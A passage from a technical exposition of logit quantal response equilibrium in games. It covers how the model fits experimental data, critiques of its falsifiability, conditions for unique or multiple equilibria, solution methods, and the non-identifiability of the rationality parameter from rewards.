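The soft recurrence can also be interpreted in terms of shocks. A player who picks the best option after seeing the shocks tends to pick one with a favourable shock. For extreme-value shocks with mean zero, the average shocked value of the chosen option is the soft maximum of the expected payoffs. In the two-step example with matching pennies, the second step was worth 0.358 to the row player in payoffs and 1.036 with the entropy bonus. The difference of 0.678 is the average shock to the action the row player chooses. A player who regards future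 shocks as real benefits should count this average shock, which gives the soft version. If the shocks are errors, they bring no benefit and the plain version is right.

The two versions make different predictions when a single choice is split into steps. Suppose a player can choose A, B or C, each worth 1. If the player chooses all at once, both versions give each option probability one third. Suppose instead that the player first chooses between A and "not A", and after "not A" chooses between B and C, without discounting. In the plain version both first-step options are worth 1, so the probability of A rises to one half. In the soft version the value of "not A" includes a bonus of $(\log 2)/\lambda$ for the later choice, which keeps the probability of A at one third. Under the invariance principle of standard game theory, inessential rearrangements of a game shouldn't affect play. McKelvey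 and Palfrey report that their model's departures from this principle match some experimental findings by Schotter and colleagues. That evidence favours the plain version for splits like this one.

They also reanalysed experiments on the centipede game, in which two players alternate, each either taking the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or passing. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes a version in which taking at the first turn gives the first player \$4 and the second player \$1, and taking at the second turn gives them \$2 and \$8 respectively. Suppose the amounts keep doubling for four turns, and a pass at the last turn gives the first player \$64 and the second player \$16. A perfectly rational second player takes \$32 at the last turn, so the first player should take \$16 just before, and so on back to the start.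 In Nash equilibrium, the first player therefore takes at once, but fewer than 10% of first players do so in experiments.

With $\lambda = 0.1$ per dollar, the plain version gives a probability of 0.83 that the second player takes at the last turn. Passing at the third turn is then worth \$17.41 to the first player, more than the \$16 from taking, because it leaves a 0.17 chance of winning \$64. Working backwards gives probabilities of taking of 0.30, 0.28, 0.46 and 0.83 at the four turns. Purely selfish players can therefore pass often, because each expects that the other may pass. McKelvey and Palfrey found that their model can account for behaviour previously attributed to altruism, though a good fit doesn't show that the players were selfish.

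### Which Nash equilibria survive as lambda grows

McKelvey and Palfrey proved in 1995 that if logit equilibria converge to a joint policy as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, that policy is a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose that one action is worse than another by $d > 0$ when everyone follows the limiting policy. Close enough to the limit, it is worse by at least $d/2$, so its softmax probability is at most $\exp(-\lambda d/2)$, which goes to zero. The limiting policy therefore gives positive probability only to best responses.

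Some Nash equilibria are not limits of this kind. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. But the expected payoff of A exceeds that of B by the probability that the other player chooses A, which is always positive under softmax choice. Each player therefore chooses A more than half the time at every positive $\lambda$, so play cannot converge to both choosing B.

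Several Nash equilibria can still be limits. We can select one by following the principal branch, the continuous path of solutions that starts from uniform play at $\lambda = 0$. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that this path leads to a unique Nash equilibrium in generic games, meaning all games except those whose payoffs happen to satisfy certain exact equations.

Consider two hunters who can each pursue a stag, which is worth 3 to each if both pursue it and 0 otherwise, or a hare, which is always worth 2. The game has an equilibrium where both hunt the stag and another where both hunt hares. Under uniform play the stag has an expected payoff of only 1.5, so as $\lambda$ rises, the probability that a hunter pursues it falls, to 0.196 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.020 at $\lambda = 2$. The principal branch therefore ends with both hunting hares, although both would be better off hunting the stag. In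 a symmetric two-action game such as this, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent who chooses each action with equal probability, which here is hunting hares. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) shows that the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium when the branch satisfies a monotonicity property.

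For games with many stages, following the path can require a lot of computation. If a strategy specifies an action at every decision point, a player with ten decision points and two actions at each has 1,024 strategies. *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) avoids this growth by reformulating logit equilibrium in terms of sequences of moves instead of complete strategies.

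### Fitting the model to experiments

To test the model, McKelvey and Palfrey looked for the $\lambda$ that makes the observed choices most probable. If player $i$ chose action $a_i$ a total of $n_i(a_i)$ times, and $\pi_i^{\lambda}$ is that player's equilibrium policy at $\lambda$, the estimate maximizes

$$\sum_i\sum_{a_i} n_i(a_i)\log \pi_i^{\lambda}(a_i).$$

One of their datasets came from Ochs's experiment with the unequal matching pennies game, where Nash equilibrium predicts Top with probability 0.5 and Left with probability 0.2. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) and *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) replicated the fits. The table shows the results.

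| Periods | Top, observed | Top, fitted | Left, observed | Left, fitted | Fitted $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.616 | 0.366 | 0.383 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.393 | 0.405 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.301 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.285 | 0.200 | ∞ |

In the first 48 periods the row players favoured Top, which the logit model predicts but Nash equilibrium doesn't. The logit model fits very closely in periods 33 to 48 but poorly for the row players in periods 1 to 16.

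The infinite estimate of $\lambda$ for the last four periods is misleading. Against opponents who chose Left 28.5% of the time, Top was worth 0.118 more than Bottom, yet the row players chose Bottom more often. The column players also favoured their worse action. No softmax response with a positive $\lambda$ favours the worse action, and the estimate is infinite only because the Nash equilibrium is the closest point that the model allows. Bland and Turocy also estimated $\lambda$ by taking the opponents' observed frequencies as given instead of solving for equilibrium, and got zero for the same four periods.

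McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted data from O'Neill's experiment with a zero-sum card game. Each player has four cards. The row player wins if both play their first card, or if they play two different cards from the other three, and the column player wins otherwise. The loser pays the winner 5 cents, or 4.565 in the 1982 cents that McKelvey and Palfrey used. In the Nash equilibrium, both play the first card 40% of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated $\lambda$ at about 1.3, as Turocy reports, and solving the fixed-point condition at that value gives 36% for the row player and 43% for the column player. Their estimate was only about 0.25 for a game from Rapoport and Boebel's experiment, in which each player has five actions.

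### Free shock distributions can match any behaviour

Good fits like these led some economists to propose quantal response equilibrium as a replacement for Nash equilibrium. But Haile and colleagues showed that if the modeller can freely choose the shock distributions, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability, in any finite one-shot game. This holds even if the shocks to different actions must be independent or must share the same distribution, as long as both aren't required.

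With two actions, the observed frequencies fix each player's expected payoffs. Suppose a player chooses the worse action with probability $p$, and its expected payoff is lower by $H$. The construction gives the better action no shock, and gives the worse action a shock of $2H$ with probability $p$ and $-2Hp/(1-p)$ otherwise. The average shock is $2Hp - 2Hp = 0$, as the model requires. The worse action looks better exactly when its shock is positive, which happens with probability $p$.

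Suppose that both drivers at the crossing go 95% of the time. Going is then worth −3.7 and waiting is worth 0, so $H = 3.7$. This reckless behaviour is an equilibrium if the shock to the payoff from going is 7.4 with probability 0.95 and −140.6 with probability 0.05. The construction works for any number of players because each player's expected payoffs depend only on the others' observed frequencies, which lets the modeller choose the shocks separately for each player.

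Goeree and colleagues give a similar example for shocks that share a distribution but are not independent. The worse action is worth 1 and the better one 2, and the shocks are constructed so that the worse action is chosen 75% of the time. The better action's shock is uniform between −4 and 4. The worse action's shock equals the better action's shock plus 2, minus 8 if the result exceeds 4. Both shocks are therefore uniform on the same interval, but the worse action's shock is higher by 2 in three quarters of cases, which outweighs the difference of 1 in value.

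Less contrived shocks can also make a player choose a worse option more often than a better one. Goeree and colleagues consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal shocks whose variances are 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The player chooses the first option about 26% of the time and the third about 74%, and almost never chooses the second, even though it is worth more than the first. Goeree and colleagues state that the first and third are each chosen about half the time, but this error does not affect their point.

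Haile and colleagues also point out that if every payoff is compatible with every pattern of choices, an observer learns nothing about unknown payoffs from watching one game. Any inference then depends on what the observer assumes about the shocks.

### What the model rules out

Haile and colleagues acknowledge that the logit form with a single $\lambda$ does rule out some behaviour. Its equilibria generally form a set of curves in the space of joint policies. The unequal matching pennies game has one curve, and the probability of Top never exceeds 0.619 on it, so players who chose Top 70% of the time would contradict the model.

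The strength of the restriction depends on the game. In a symmetric game with two actions, if both players behave alike, there is only one probability to explain and one parameter to adjust. Haile and colleagues also discuss a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper in which each player has three actions, one of which can lose 15. Above a certain $\lambda$, the logit model gives these losing actions almost no probability. The remaining probability can be divided in almost any way between each player's other two actions, provided that the Nash equilibrium action is at least as likely as the alternative.

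Goeree and colleagues replied in 2005 by restricting the response functions directly. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, these functions satisfy four axioms:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- The probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Raising an action's expected payoff, with the others held fixed, raises its probability.
- An action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower expected payoff.

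In the unequal matching pennies game, the last axiom alone requires the probability of Top to be above 0.5 and that of Left to be between 0.2 and 0.5, apart from boundary cases. This region covers 15% of all possible combinations of the two probabilities. Ochs's data fall inside this region in the first three blocks and outside it in the last, which covers only four periods. Goeree and colleagues (2018) add that independent, identically distributed shocks are enough for sharp predictions even in a single game, and that nearly all applications assume them.

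Allowing a separate $\lambda$ for each player loses much of this precision, because any point inside the rectangle then satisfies the logit equations for some pair of $\lambda$ values. For periods 1 to 16, an exact fit requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.47 for the row players and 9.1 for the column players, far from the shared estimate of 1.85.

Comparisons across games are a stronger test. If the shock distribution stays the same and there are only two actions, an action cannot become less frequent when its payoff advantage grows. Haile and colleagues generalize this to more actions. If a player's actions are ranked by how much their expected payoffs rose between two games, relative to the average over those actions, the combined probability of the top one, the top two and so on must not fall.

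The same reasoning applies to one game played at different times. Between the first and third blocks of Ochs's experiment, Top's advantage fell from 0.231 to 0.142, but the rate at which row players chose Top rose from 52.7% to 61.0%. Unless this is sampling error, their shocks must have changed as they gained experience.

Many studies avoid this test by estimating a new $\lambda$ for each version of a game. Of the studies that kept it fixed, Haile and colleagues cite one success, in the traveler's dilemma. They also cite a formal rejection by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey in 2002 and poor predictions across games in work by Camerer, Ho and Chong. One likely reason for the failures is the size of the payoffs. If a player picks the better of two options 60% of the time, a softmax with the same $\lambda$ predicts 98% when all payoffs are ten times larger. Laury and Holt found no such decline in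 randomness when they raised the stakes. A rule that makes probabilities proportional to a power of the payoffs fitted their data better, because its predictions don't change when all payoffs are multiplied by ten.

Regular equilibrium allows rules of this kind, which shocks added to payoffs cannot produce. But its axioms don't determine how behaviour should change from one game to another. Haile and colleagues note that shock-based models can predict behaviour across games only if we assume that the shock distribution stays the same. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* narrows the predictions by instead adding symmetry axioms for players and actions, and it still includes the logit model as a special case.

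Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium relaxes the assumption that players have correct beliefs. Players still choose the actions they believe are better more often, but their beliefs only have to rank the actions in the same order as the opponents' actual behaviour would. In the unequal matching pennies game, a row player may believe that Left has probability 0.9 when it is really 0.3, since Top is better in both cases. The theory predicts sets of joint policies instead of single points and has no $\lambda$ to estimate. Together, these sets contain the same choices that regular quantal response equilibrium allows, so dropping correct beliefs does not widen the range of behaviour the theory can explain.

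## How many solutions there are and how to find them

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If the other player chooses A with probability $p$, A is worth $p$ and B is worth $1-p$, so A's advantage is $2p-1$. The more often one player chooses A, the more often the other does in response. In a solution both must therefore choose A equally often, because the player facing the more frequent A would otherwise have to be the one who chooses it more. The fixed-point condition becomes a single equation:

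$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\lambda(2p-1))}.$$

Choosing uniformly at random, $p = 0.5$, solves the fixed-point equation for every $\lambda$. The right-hand side is steepest there, with slope $\lambda/2$. For $\lambda \le 2$ the slope never exceeds 1, so the curve crosses the line where the right-hand side equals $p$ only once. For $\lambda > 2$ the curve is above that line just to the right of 0.5 and below it at $p = 1$, so it must cross again in between. By symmetry, it also crosses to the left of 0.5. At $\lambda = 3$ the three solutions are about 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93.

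The crossing also has three solutions at $\lambda = 1$. When the two drivers responded to each other in turn, they moved away from the solution at 0.40. If they continue, they settle on another solution, in which the first driver goes 4% of the time and the second 85%. The third solution swaps the two drivers' percentages.

In two-player games with two actions, new solutions can appear only where the product of the two players' response slopes equals 1, according to *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010). In the coordination game, both slopes at 0.5 are $\lambda/2$, so their product equals 1 when $\lambda = 2$. The paper also shows that a tiny change in the players' rationality parameters can make behaviour jump when the solution they were following disappears.

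### Several solutions with one Nash equilibrium

The coordination game and the crossing have several Nash equilibria, but a game with only one Nash equilibrium can also have several logit equilibria. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0.05 if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3.05 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better by 1.05 if the other player cooperates and by 0.05 if the other player defects, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

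If the players cooperate with probabilities $x$ and $y$, defecting is worth $0.05 + y$ more to the first player and $0.05 + x$ more to the second. At $\lambda = 10$ the condition is

$$x = \frac{1}{1+\exp(0.5+10y)}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+\exp(0.5+10x)}.$$

Both players cooperating with probability 0.135 is a solution. Cooperation probabilities of $x = 0.023$ and $y = 0.325$ are also a solution, as are the same values with the players swapped. In these unequal solutions, one player almost always defects, so the other loses little by cooperating and does so about a third of the time, which gives the first player a strong reason to defect.

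The game has three solutions for $\lambda$ between about 7 and 61, and one outside this range. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (Harris, McCallum and Harré, 2026; first online in 2023) calls such a pattern a "pleated loop", in which two extra solutions branch off at one value of $\lambda$ and merge again at a higher one. The extra solutions are therefore consistent with the result that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibrium as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

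The coordination game at $\lambda = 3$ shows that a finite game can have more than one quantal response equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) wrongly states that the equilibrium is unique in every finite game, citing McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper. Its algorithm solves for a quantal response equilibrium at each stage, and the paper claims that uniqueness removes the problem of choosing among equilibria.

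### Several solutions with one agent

With plain returns, even one agent can have several solutions. Suppose that at each step an agent can continue, which pays 0.2 and leads to the same choice again, or quit, which pays nothing and ends the task. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.98$. If $w$ is the return from continuing, the agent continues with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, and the plain version requires

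$$w = 0.2 + 0.98\,\frac{w}{1+e^{-w}}.$$

This equation has three solutions, $w = 0.52$, $2.99$ and $9.98$, at which the agent continues with probability 0.627, 0.952 and 0.99995 respectively. The agent is in effect playing a coordination game with its own future choices, because the more likely it is to continue later, the more it loses by quitting now. If it will probably quit soon by mistake, it has little to gain from continuing now, so it often quits.

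The soft version replaces the last term with $0.98\log(1+e^w)$ and has only one solution, $w = 10.0$. The soft maximum never widens the gap between two value estimates, but the plain average can, because raising one action's return also makes the agent choose it more often. In the example, a small increase in $w$ can raise the plain value by up to 1.10 times as much, and a discount factor of 0.98 is not small enough to offset this.

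Asadi and Littman (2017), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, published what they believe was the first example of this kind, a task with two states and two actions. They found two solutions for a range of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 16.55$, the estimates of SARSA, an algorithm that learns action values from experience, kept moving between the two. The paper replaces the plain average with "mellowmax", which is the soft maximum with the exponentials averaged instead of summed. Mellowmax has a single solution for the same reason that the soft version does.

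### When players are insensitive enough to payoffs

With a small enough $\lambda$, the solution is always unique. Take a one-shot game with $n$ players, and let $\delta$ be the most that one player's switch of action can change another player's payoff from any given action. Compare two joint policies in which no player's probability of choosing from any set of actions differs by more than $D$. Then:

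- The expected payoff of each action differs by at most $\delta(n-1)D$, so the gap between two actions differs by at most twice that.
- The softmax turns a change in a payoff gap into a change in probability that is at most $\lambda/4$ times as large.
- The responses therefore differ by at most $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\delta(n-1)D$.

If $\lambda < 2/(\delta(n-1))$, the response map is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two different joint policies closer together by at least a fixed factor. There can't be two different solutions, because the map would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. For the coordination game, $n = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, so the bound is 2, which is exactly the true limit.

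*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves uniqueness for only half this range, $\lambda < 1/(\delta(n-1))$. But it also shows that a continuous-time model of Q-learning, in which agents gradually adjust their action values, converges to the solution.

These bounds shrink as players are added, even if each player interacts with only a few others. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replace the number of players with properties of the network that connects them. Suppose each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate games with its neighbours, and every connected pair plays the same game with payoff matrices $A$ and $B$. The solution is unique if

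$$\frac{1}{\lambda} > \frac{1}{2}\,\|A+B^{\top}\|_2\,\|G\|_2.$$

The matrix $G$ has a 1 for each connected pair of players and 0 elsewhere, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The factor $\|A+B^{\top}\|_2$ measures how much the two players' interests coincide. The table compares the bound with the true limit for 101 players who play the coordination game with their neighbours. In this game, the true limit is $2/\|G\|_2$.

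| Network | $\Vert G\Vert_2$ | Guaranteed unique below | Actually unique up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
| Star, one player linked to the other 100 | 10 | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 100 | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.02$ |

The bound is too strict by a factor of two in all three networks, but it captures how the limit depends on the network. For a ring, the bound doesn't change with the number of players. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to random networks and relates the bound to the expected number of neighbours. In its simulations, learning converged with 200 agents when each had few neighbours.

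Guarantees of this kind are much weaker for Markov games, because a change in policy also affects all later rewards. Combining the softmax bound with the earlier bound on values shows that the plain version has one solution if $\lambda < (1-\gamma)^2/(nR)$, where $R$ is the largest reward in absolute value. For four cars with rewards between −4 and 2 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this guarantee applies only when $\lambda$ is below 0.0006, which makes the cars' choices almost random.

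### When players' interests are opposed

In a two-player zero-sum game played once, the solution is unique for every finite $\lambda$. Let $A$ hold the row player's payoffs, and suppose that $(\mu,\nu)$ and $(\mu',\nu')$ are both solutions. The softmax makes $\log\mu(a)$ equal to $\lambda$ times the expected payoff of $a$, plus a constant. Subtracting the same equation for $\mu'$, multiplying by $\mu(a)-\mu'(a)$ and summing over actions removes the constants. Doing this for both players gives

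$$\sum_a(\mu(a)-\mu'(a))(\log\mu(a)-\log\mu'(a)) = \lambda(\mu-\mu')^{\top}A(\nu-\nu'),$$

$$\sum_b(\nu(b)-\nu'(b))(\log\nu(b)-\log\nu'(b)) = -\lambda(\mu-\mu')^{\top}A(\nu-\nu').$$

The right-hand sides sum to zero, so the left-hand sides do too. The logarithm is increasing, so no term on the left can be negative. Every term is therefore zero, and the two solutions are the same.

Ma gives the corresponding result for any number of players whose payoffs come from games between pairs and always add up to zero. The restriction to pairs is necessary. If a third player with no choices pays the two players of the coordination game their payoffs, the three payoffs add up to zero, but there are still three solutions at $\lambda = 3$. The result also requires every player to randomize. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) gives a seven-agent example where several equilibria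 remain when only some agents randomize.

For two-player zero-sum Markov games, *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* uses the soft value that subtracts the opponent's entropy. Each round of value iteration multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so there is only one solution. With the plain version, a game with no fixed last step can have more than one. For example, we can turn the problem of the agent that can continue or quit into a zero-sum game by adding an opponent that has only one action and receives the negative of the agent's rewards. This game still has three solutions.

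Chen and colleagues give a uniqueness condition for their Markov games, which use the soft version with $\lambda = 1$. If $y^i$ lists how often player $i$ takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, player $i$'s rewards are

$$r^i = b^i + \sum_j C^{ij}y^j,$$

so $b^i$ is the part that doesn't depend on anyone's behaviour and $C^{ij}$ describes the effect of player $j$. Stack these matrices into one large matrix $C$. The solution is unique if $z^{\top}Cz \le 0$ for every vector $z$, and the same holds for each $C^{ii}$ separately.

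The reason is similar to the zero-sum case. If two solutions differed by $z$, the interaction term $z^{\top}Cz$ would have to equal a positive amount contributed by the entropy terms, which is impossible if $z^{\top}Cz$ is never positive. Congestion typically satisfies this condition, because the more often players use a road, the less it is worth to each of them. The coordination game does not, because an action is worth more when the other player chooses it more often.

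Such conditions are sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, Blevins and Jeong (2026) searched for equilibria at more than 100 million parameter settings of a model in which two firms enter and leave a market. The firms face private random shocks and never move at the same instant. The equilibrium was often unique even where the theorems did not apply. But up to 16% of cases had several equilibria when the market could not profitably support both firms, the firms discounted at standard rates and moves were not too rare. These cases typically had two stable equilibria in which the firms behaved differently from each other and an unstable one in which they behaved alike, much as at the crossing.

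### Iteration and path-following

The simplest way to look for a solution is to start with some set of policies and repeatedly replace every policy with the softmax response to the others. In the matching pennies game with unequal stakes, the solution is unique at every $\lambda$, but this method doesn't always find it. The slopes of the players' responses at the solution determine whether the method converges to it from nearby policies.

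| $\lambda$ | Row player's slope | Column player's slope | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | −1.04 | −0.68 |
| 3 | 0.99 | −1.44 | −1.42 |

Two rounds of simultaneous responses multiply a small error by the product of the slopes. At $\lambda = 2$, the error changes sign and shrinks to 68% of its size, so play spirals in towards the solution. At $\lambda = 3$, the error grows by 42% and play spirals outward until the row player's probability of Top swings between about 0.36 and 0.89. The switch from inward to outward spirals happens near $\lambda = 2.5$.

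Damping helps by moving each policy only part of the way to its response. If players move halfway at $\lambda = 3$, errors near the solution shrink by about 22% per round. But damping can't make every solution reachable. In the coordination game at $\lambda = 3$, the response to a small deviation from the solution at $p = 0.5$ is a deviation 1.5 times as large in the same direction, so even a small step toward the response moves the players further away. They end up near $p = 0.07$ or $p = 0.93$, depending on where they start.

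Path-following does not require responses to converge. It traces the principal branch from uniform play, using each solution as the first guess for the next. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) uses this method because the equations may have more than one solution at a given $\lambda$. Gambit predicts the next point from the direction of the path, then corrects it with Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation to the equations. It measures its steps along the path instead of in $\lambda$, so it can continue where the path turns back towards lower values of $\lambda$. sGameSolver applies path-following to Markov games.

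Following one path may not find every solution. Suppose the payoff for matching on A in the coordination game is 1.1 instead of 1. At $\lambda = 3$, the path from uniform play reaches a solution where each player chooses A with probability 0.95. Two other solutions, with probabilities 0.43 and 0.07, lie on a separate curve, so an analyst who follows only the first path would not discover that players could also settle on B.

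### Solving the equations and fitting rewards

Chen and colleagues solve for the discounted frequencies $y^i$ directly, along with the soft values $v^i$. In their games, the fixed-point condition consists of two sets of equations:

$$\log\frac{y^i_{sa}}{\sum_b y^i_{sb}} = r^i_{sa} + \gamma\sum_{s'}P^i(s'\mid s,a)\,v^i_{s'} - v^i_s,$$

$$\sum_a y^i_{sa} = \rho^i_s + \gamma\sum_{s',a}P^i(s\mid s',a)\,y^i_{s'a}.$$

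The fraction in the first equation is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, so the equation is the softmax rule in logarithms. In the second equation, the visits to a state equal the probability $\rho^i_s$ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other steps. The solver minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the two sides of each equation. Since a solution exists, the minimum is zero, and a larger result means the solver stopped too early.

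To infer rewards, Chen and colleagues look for the $b$ and $C$ whose solution $y$ minimizes $\|y-\hat{y}\|^2$, the squared distance to the observed frequencies $\hat{y}$. To find out how the solution changes when a reward changes, they use implicit differentiation. They differentiate the equations and solve the resulting linear system, which avoids differentiating through every step of the solver.

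The crossing shows the calculation in one dimension. If driving alone is worth $r$ instead of 2, the symmetric solution satisfies $p = 1/(1+\exp(-(r-(r+4)p)))$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $r$ and collecting the terms in $dp/dr$ gives

$$\frac{dp}{dr} = \frac{p(1-p)^2}{1+(r+4)p(1-p)}.$$

At $r = 2$ and $p = 0.40$ this is 0.059. Holding the other driver's policy fixed would give only the numerator, 0.144, which overstates the effect because each driver becomes more cautious when the other goes more often. The method fails where solutions appear or merge, because the linear system then has no unique answer. Chen and colleagues use a pseudoinverse there, which always gives a direction for the next step, though it may be inaccurate.

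After each solve, their algorithm adjusts $b$ and $C$ to reduce the error and moves them back into the allowed set if they leave it. They tested it on a simulation in which two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a five-by-five grid. The data were 100 six-step recordings of predators trained by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they ran a version that sets $C$ to zero and so treats each player's rewards as independent of the others' behaviour. Over ten random starting points, the full method ended with a squared error below 1, while the independent version averaged more than 590.

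This gap is not good evidence that the interaction terms are needed to fit the data. If the full model reproduces the frequencies $y$ with parameters $b$ and $C$, the independent model reproduces them with fixed rewards $b + Cy$, since the equations are then identical. The independent model must therefore have done worse because its allowed rewards were too limited or because its search stopped at a poor fit. The two models' predictions differ only when someone's behaviour changes, because the rewards $b + Cy$ then change with $y$ in the full model but stay fixed in the independent one.

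## What the rationality parameter measures

An observer who has only recorded behaviour knows neither $\lambda$ nor the rewards, and the fixed-point condition can't separate the two.

### Only the product of lambda and reward matters

In the plain version, multiplying agent $i$'s rewards by a positive number $k$ multiplies its returns by $k$. Dividing its $\lambda$ by $k$ cancels the change, so the same policies remain a solution. The soft version behaves the same way, as multiplying its equations by $\lambda$ shows:

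$$\lambda Q_i(s,a) = \lambda r_i(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\lambda V_i(s'),$$

$$\lambda V_i(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\lambda Q_i(s,a) + H(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)).$$

Rewards and $\lambda$ appear only as the product $\lambda r_i$. At the crossing, drivers with $\lambda = 1$ and payoffs of 2 and −4 have the same solutions as drivers with $\lambda = 0.1$ and payoffs of 20 and −40. A careful driver with little at stake therefore looks the same as a careless driver with a lot at stake. If each agent has its own $\lambda$, each agent's rewards have their own unknown scale.

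$\lambda$ has units of one over payoff, so comparing raw values across games can mislead. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites behavioural estimates of 4 to 16 for payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. Its users' values are typically around \$0.005, so it converts this range to 800 to 3,200 per dollar. Rescaling can also reverse which players appear more precise. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated $\lambda$ at about 1.3 for O'Neill's card game and 1.85 for the first block of Ochs's matching pennies. Payoffs span 9.13 in the card game and only 1.11 in matching pennies, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the estimates become about 12 and 2.

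Chen and colleagues set the rationality parameter to 1, so the reward they infer is $\lambda r_i$, where $\lambda$ is the agents' actual rationality parameter. This scaling is harmless for reproducing behaviour, and for predicting behaviour under new rules if the agents keep the same rewards and the same $\lambda$. It also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, because multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change its best responses.

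The choice of $\lambda$ matters when someone compares or adds rewards across agents. Suppose a planner must give one of two drivers priority, which is worth 2 to the first driver and 3 to the second. If the first driver has $\lambda = 2$ and the second has $\lambda = 0.5$, an observer who assumes $\lambda = 1$ infers values of 4 and 1.5, and the planner picks the wrong driver. Combining inferred rewards with known amounts of money causes a similar problem. If the other driver's policy stays fixed, a toll of 1 on driving lowers the log odds of driving by 2 for the first driver and 0.5 for the second, but the observer would predict a drop of 1 for both.

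### Estimating reward and temperature together

Virk and colleagues estimate both quantities in two-player zero-sum games by assuming that the overall size of the rewards is known. They write the payoff as $Q(a,b) = \phi(a,b)^{\top}\theta$, where $\phi$ lists known features of the two actions and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. Both players share the temperature $\tau = 1/\lambda$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax and comparing each action with the first gives, for the maximizing player,

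$$\sum_b \nu(b)\left(\phi(a,b)-\phi(1,b)\right)^{\top}\theta = \tau\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)}.$$

The opponent's choices give similar equations. Stacking them all produces $X\theta = \tau y$, where $X$ depends on the features and policies and $y$ contains the log odds. If $\theta$ and $\tau$ solve this system, so do $k\theta$ and $k\tau$. Virk and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the length of $\theta$ is a known number $C$. They prove that the solution is then unique if and only if two conditions hold:

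- **Rank.** The columns of $X$ are linearly independent, so every change in the weights affects at least one comparison. This requires at least as many equations as features.
- **Non-uniformity.** At least one player favours some actions over others, so $y$ is not zero. This follows from the rank condition if $\theta$ is not zero.

The estimator replaces the policies with observed frequencies and estimates $\theta/\tau$ by the least-squares solution $w$ of $Xw = y$. It then sets $\hat\tau = C/\|w\|$ and $\hat\theta = \hat\tau w$. For example, $w = (3, 4)$ has length 5. Assuming $C = 1$ gives a temperature of 0.2 and weights of $(0.6, 0.8)$, while $C = 10$ gives a temperature of 2 and weights of $(6, 8)$.

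The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many observations halve it. The bound is looser when $X$ is close to violating the rank condition. It is also looser when some actions are rare, because the logarithm of a small frequency is unstable. For Markov games, Virk and colleagues assume that returns are linear in the features, combine the equations from all states, and recover the rewards by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. In simulations with eight states, the error fell at about the same rate even when they estimated the transition probabilities from the data.

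They also compared their method with one that assumes a temperature. The simulated games had ten actions per player, a true temperature of 2 and weights of length 1, with 10,000 observations.

| Method | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Temperature estimated, length known | 0.124 |
| Temperature correctly assumed to be 2 | 0.140 |
| Temperature wrongly assumed to be 1 | 0.503 |
| Temperature wrongly assumed to be 4 | 1.045 |

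Halving a vector of length 1 produces an error of 0.5, and doubling it produces an error of 1. The wrong temperatures therefore did little except rescale the weights. The new method did well without the temperature because it used the known length of the weights instead.

If the assumed length of $\theta$ is wrong, the estimates of $\tau$ and $\theta$ are wrong by the same factor, but the direction of $\theta$ is unaffected. In simulations where the assumed length ranged from a tenth to ten times the true length, the error in direction stayed low. Which features matter most to the players can thus be estimated from the data, but how rational the players appear depends on the assumed length.

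### One lambda or two in matching pennies

When the payoffs are known, choices can reveal $\lambda$. In periods 1 to 16 of Ochs's experiment, the row players chose Top 52.7% of the time and the column players chose Left 36.6% of the time. Dividing the log odds of each action by its payoff advantage gives a separate estimate for each role:

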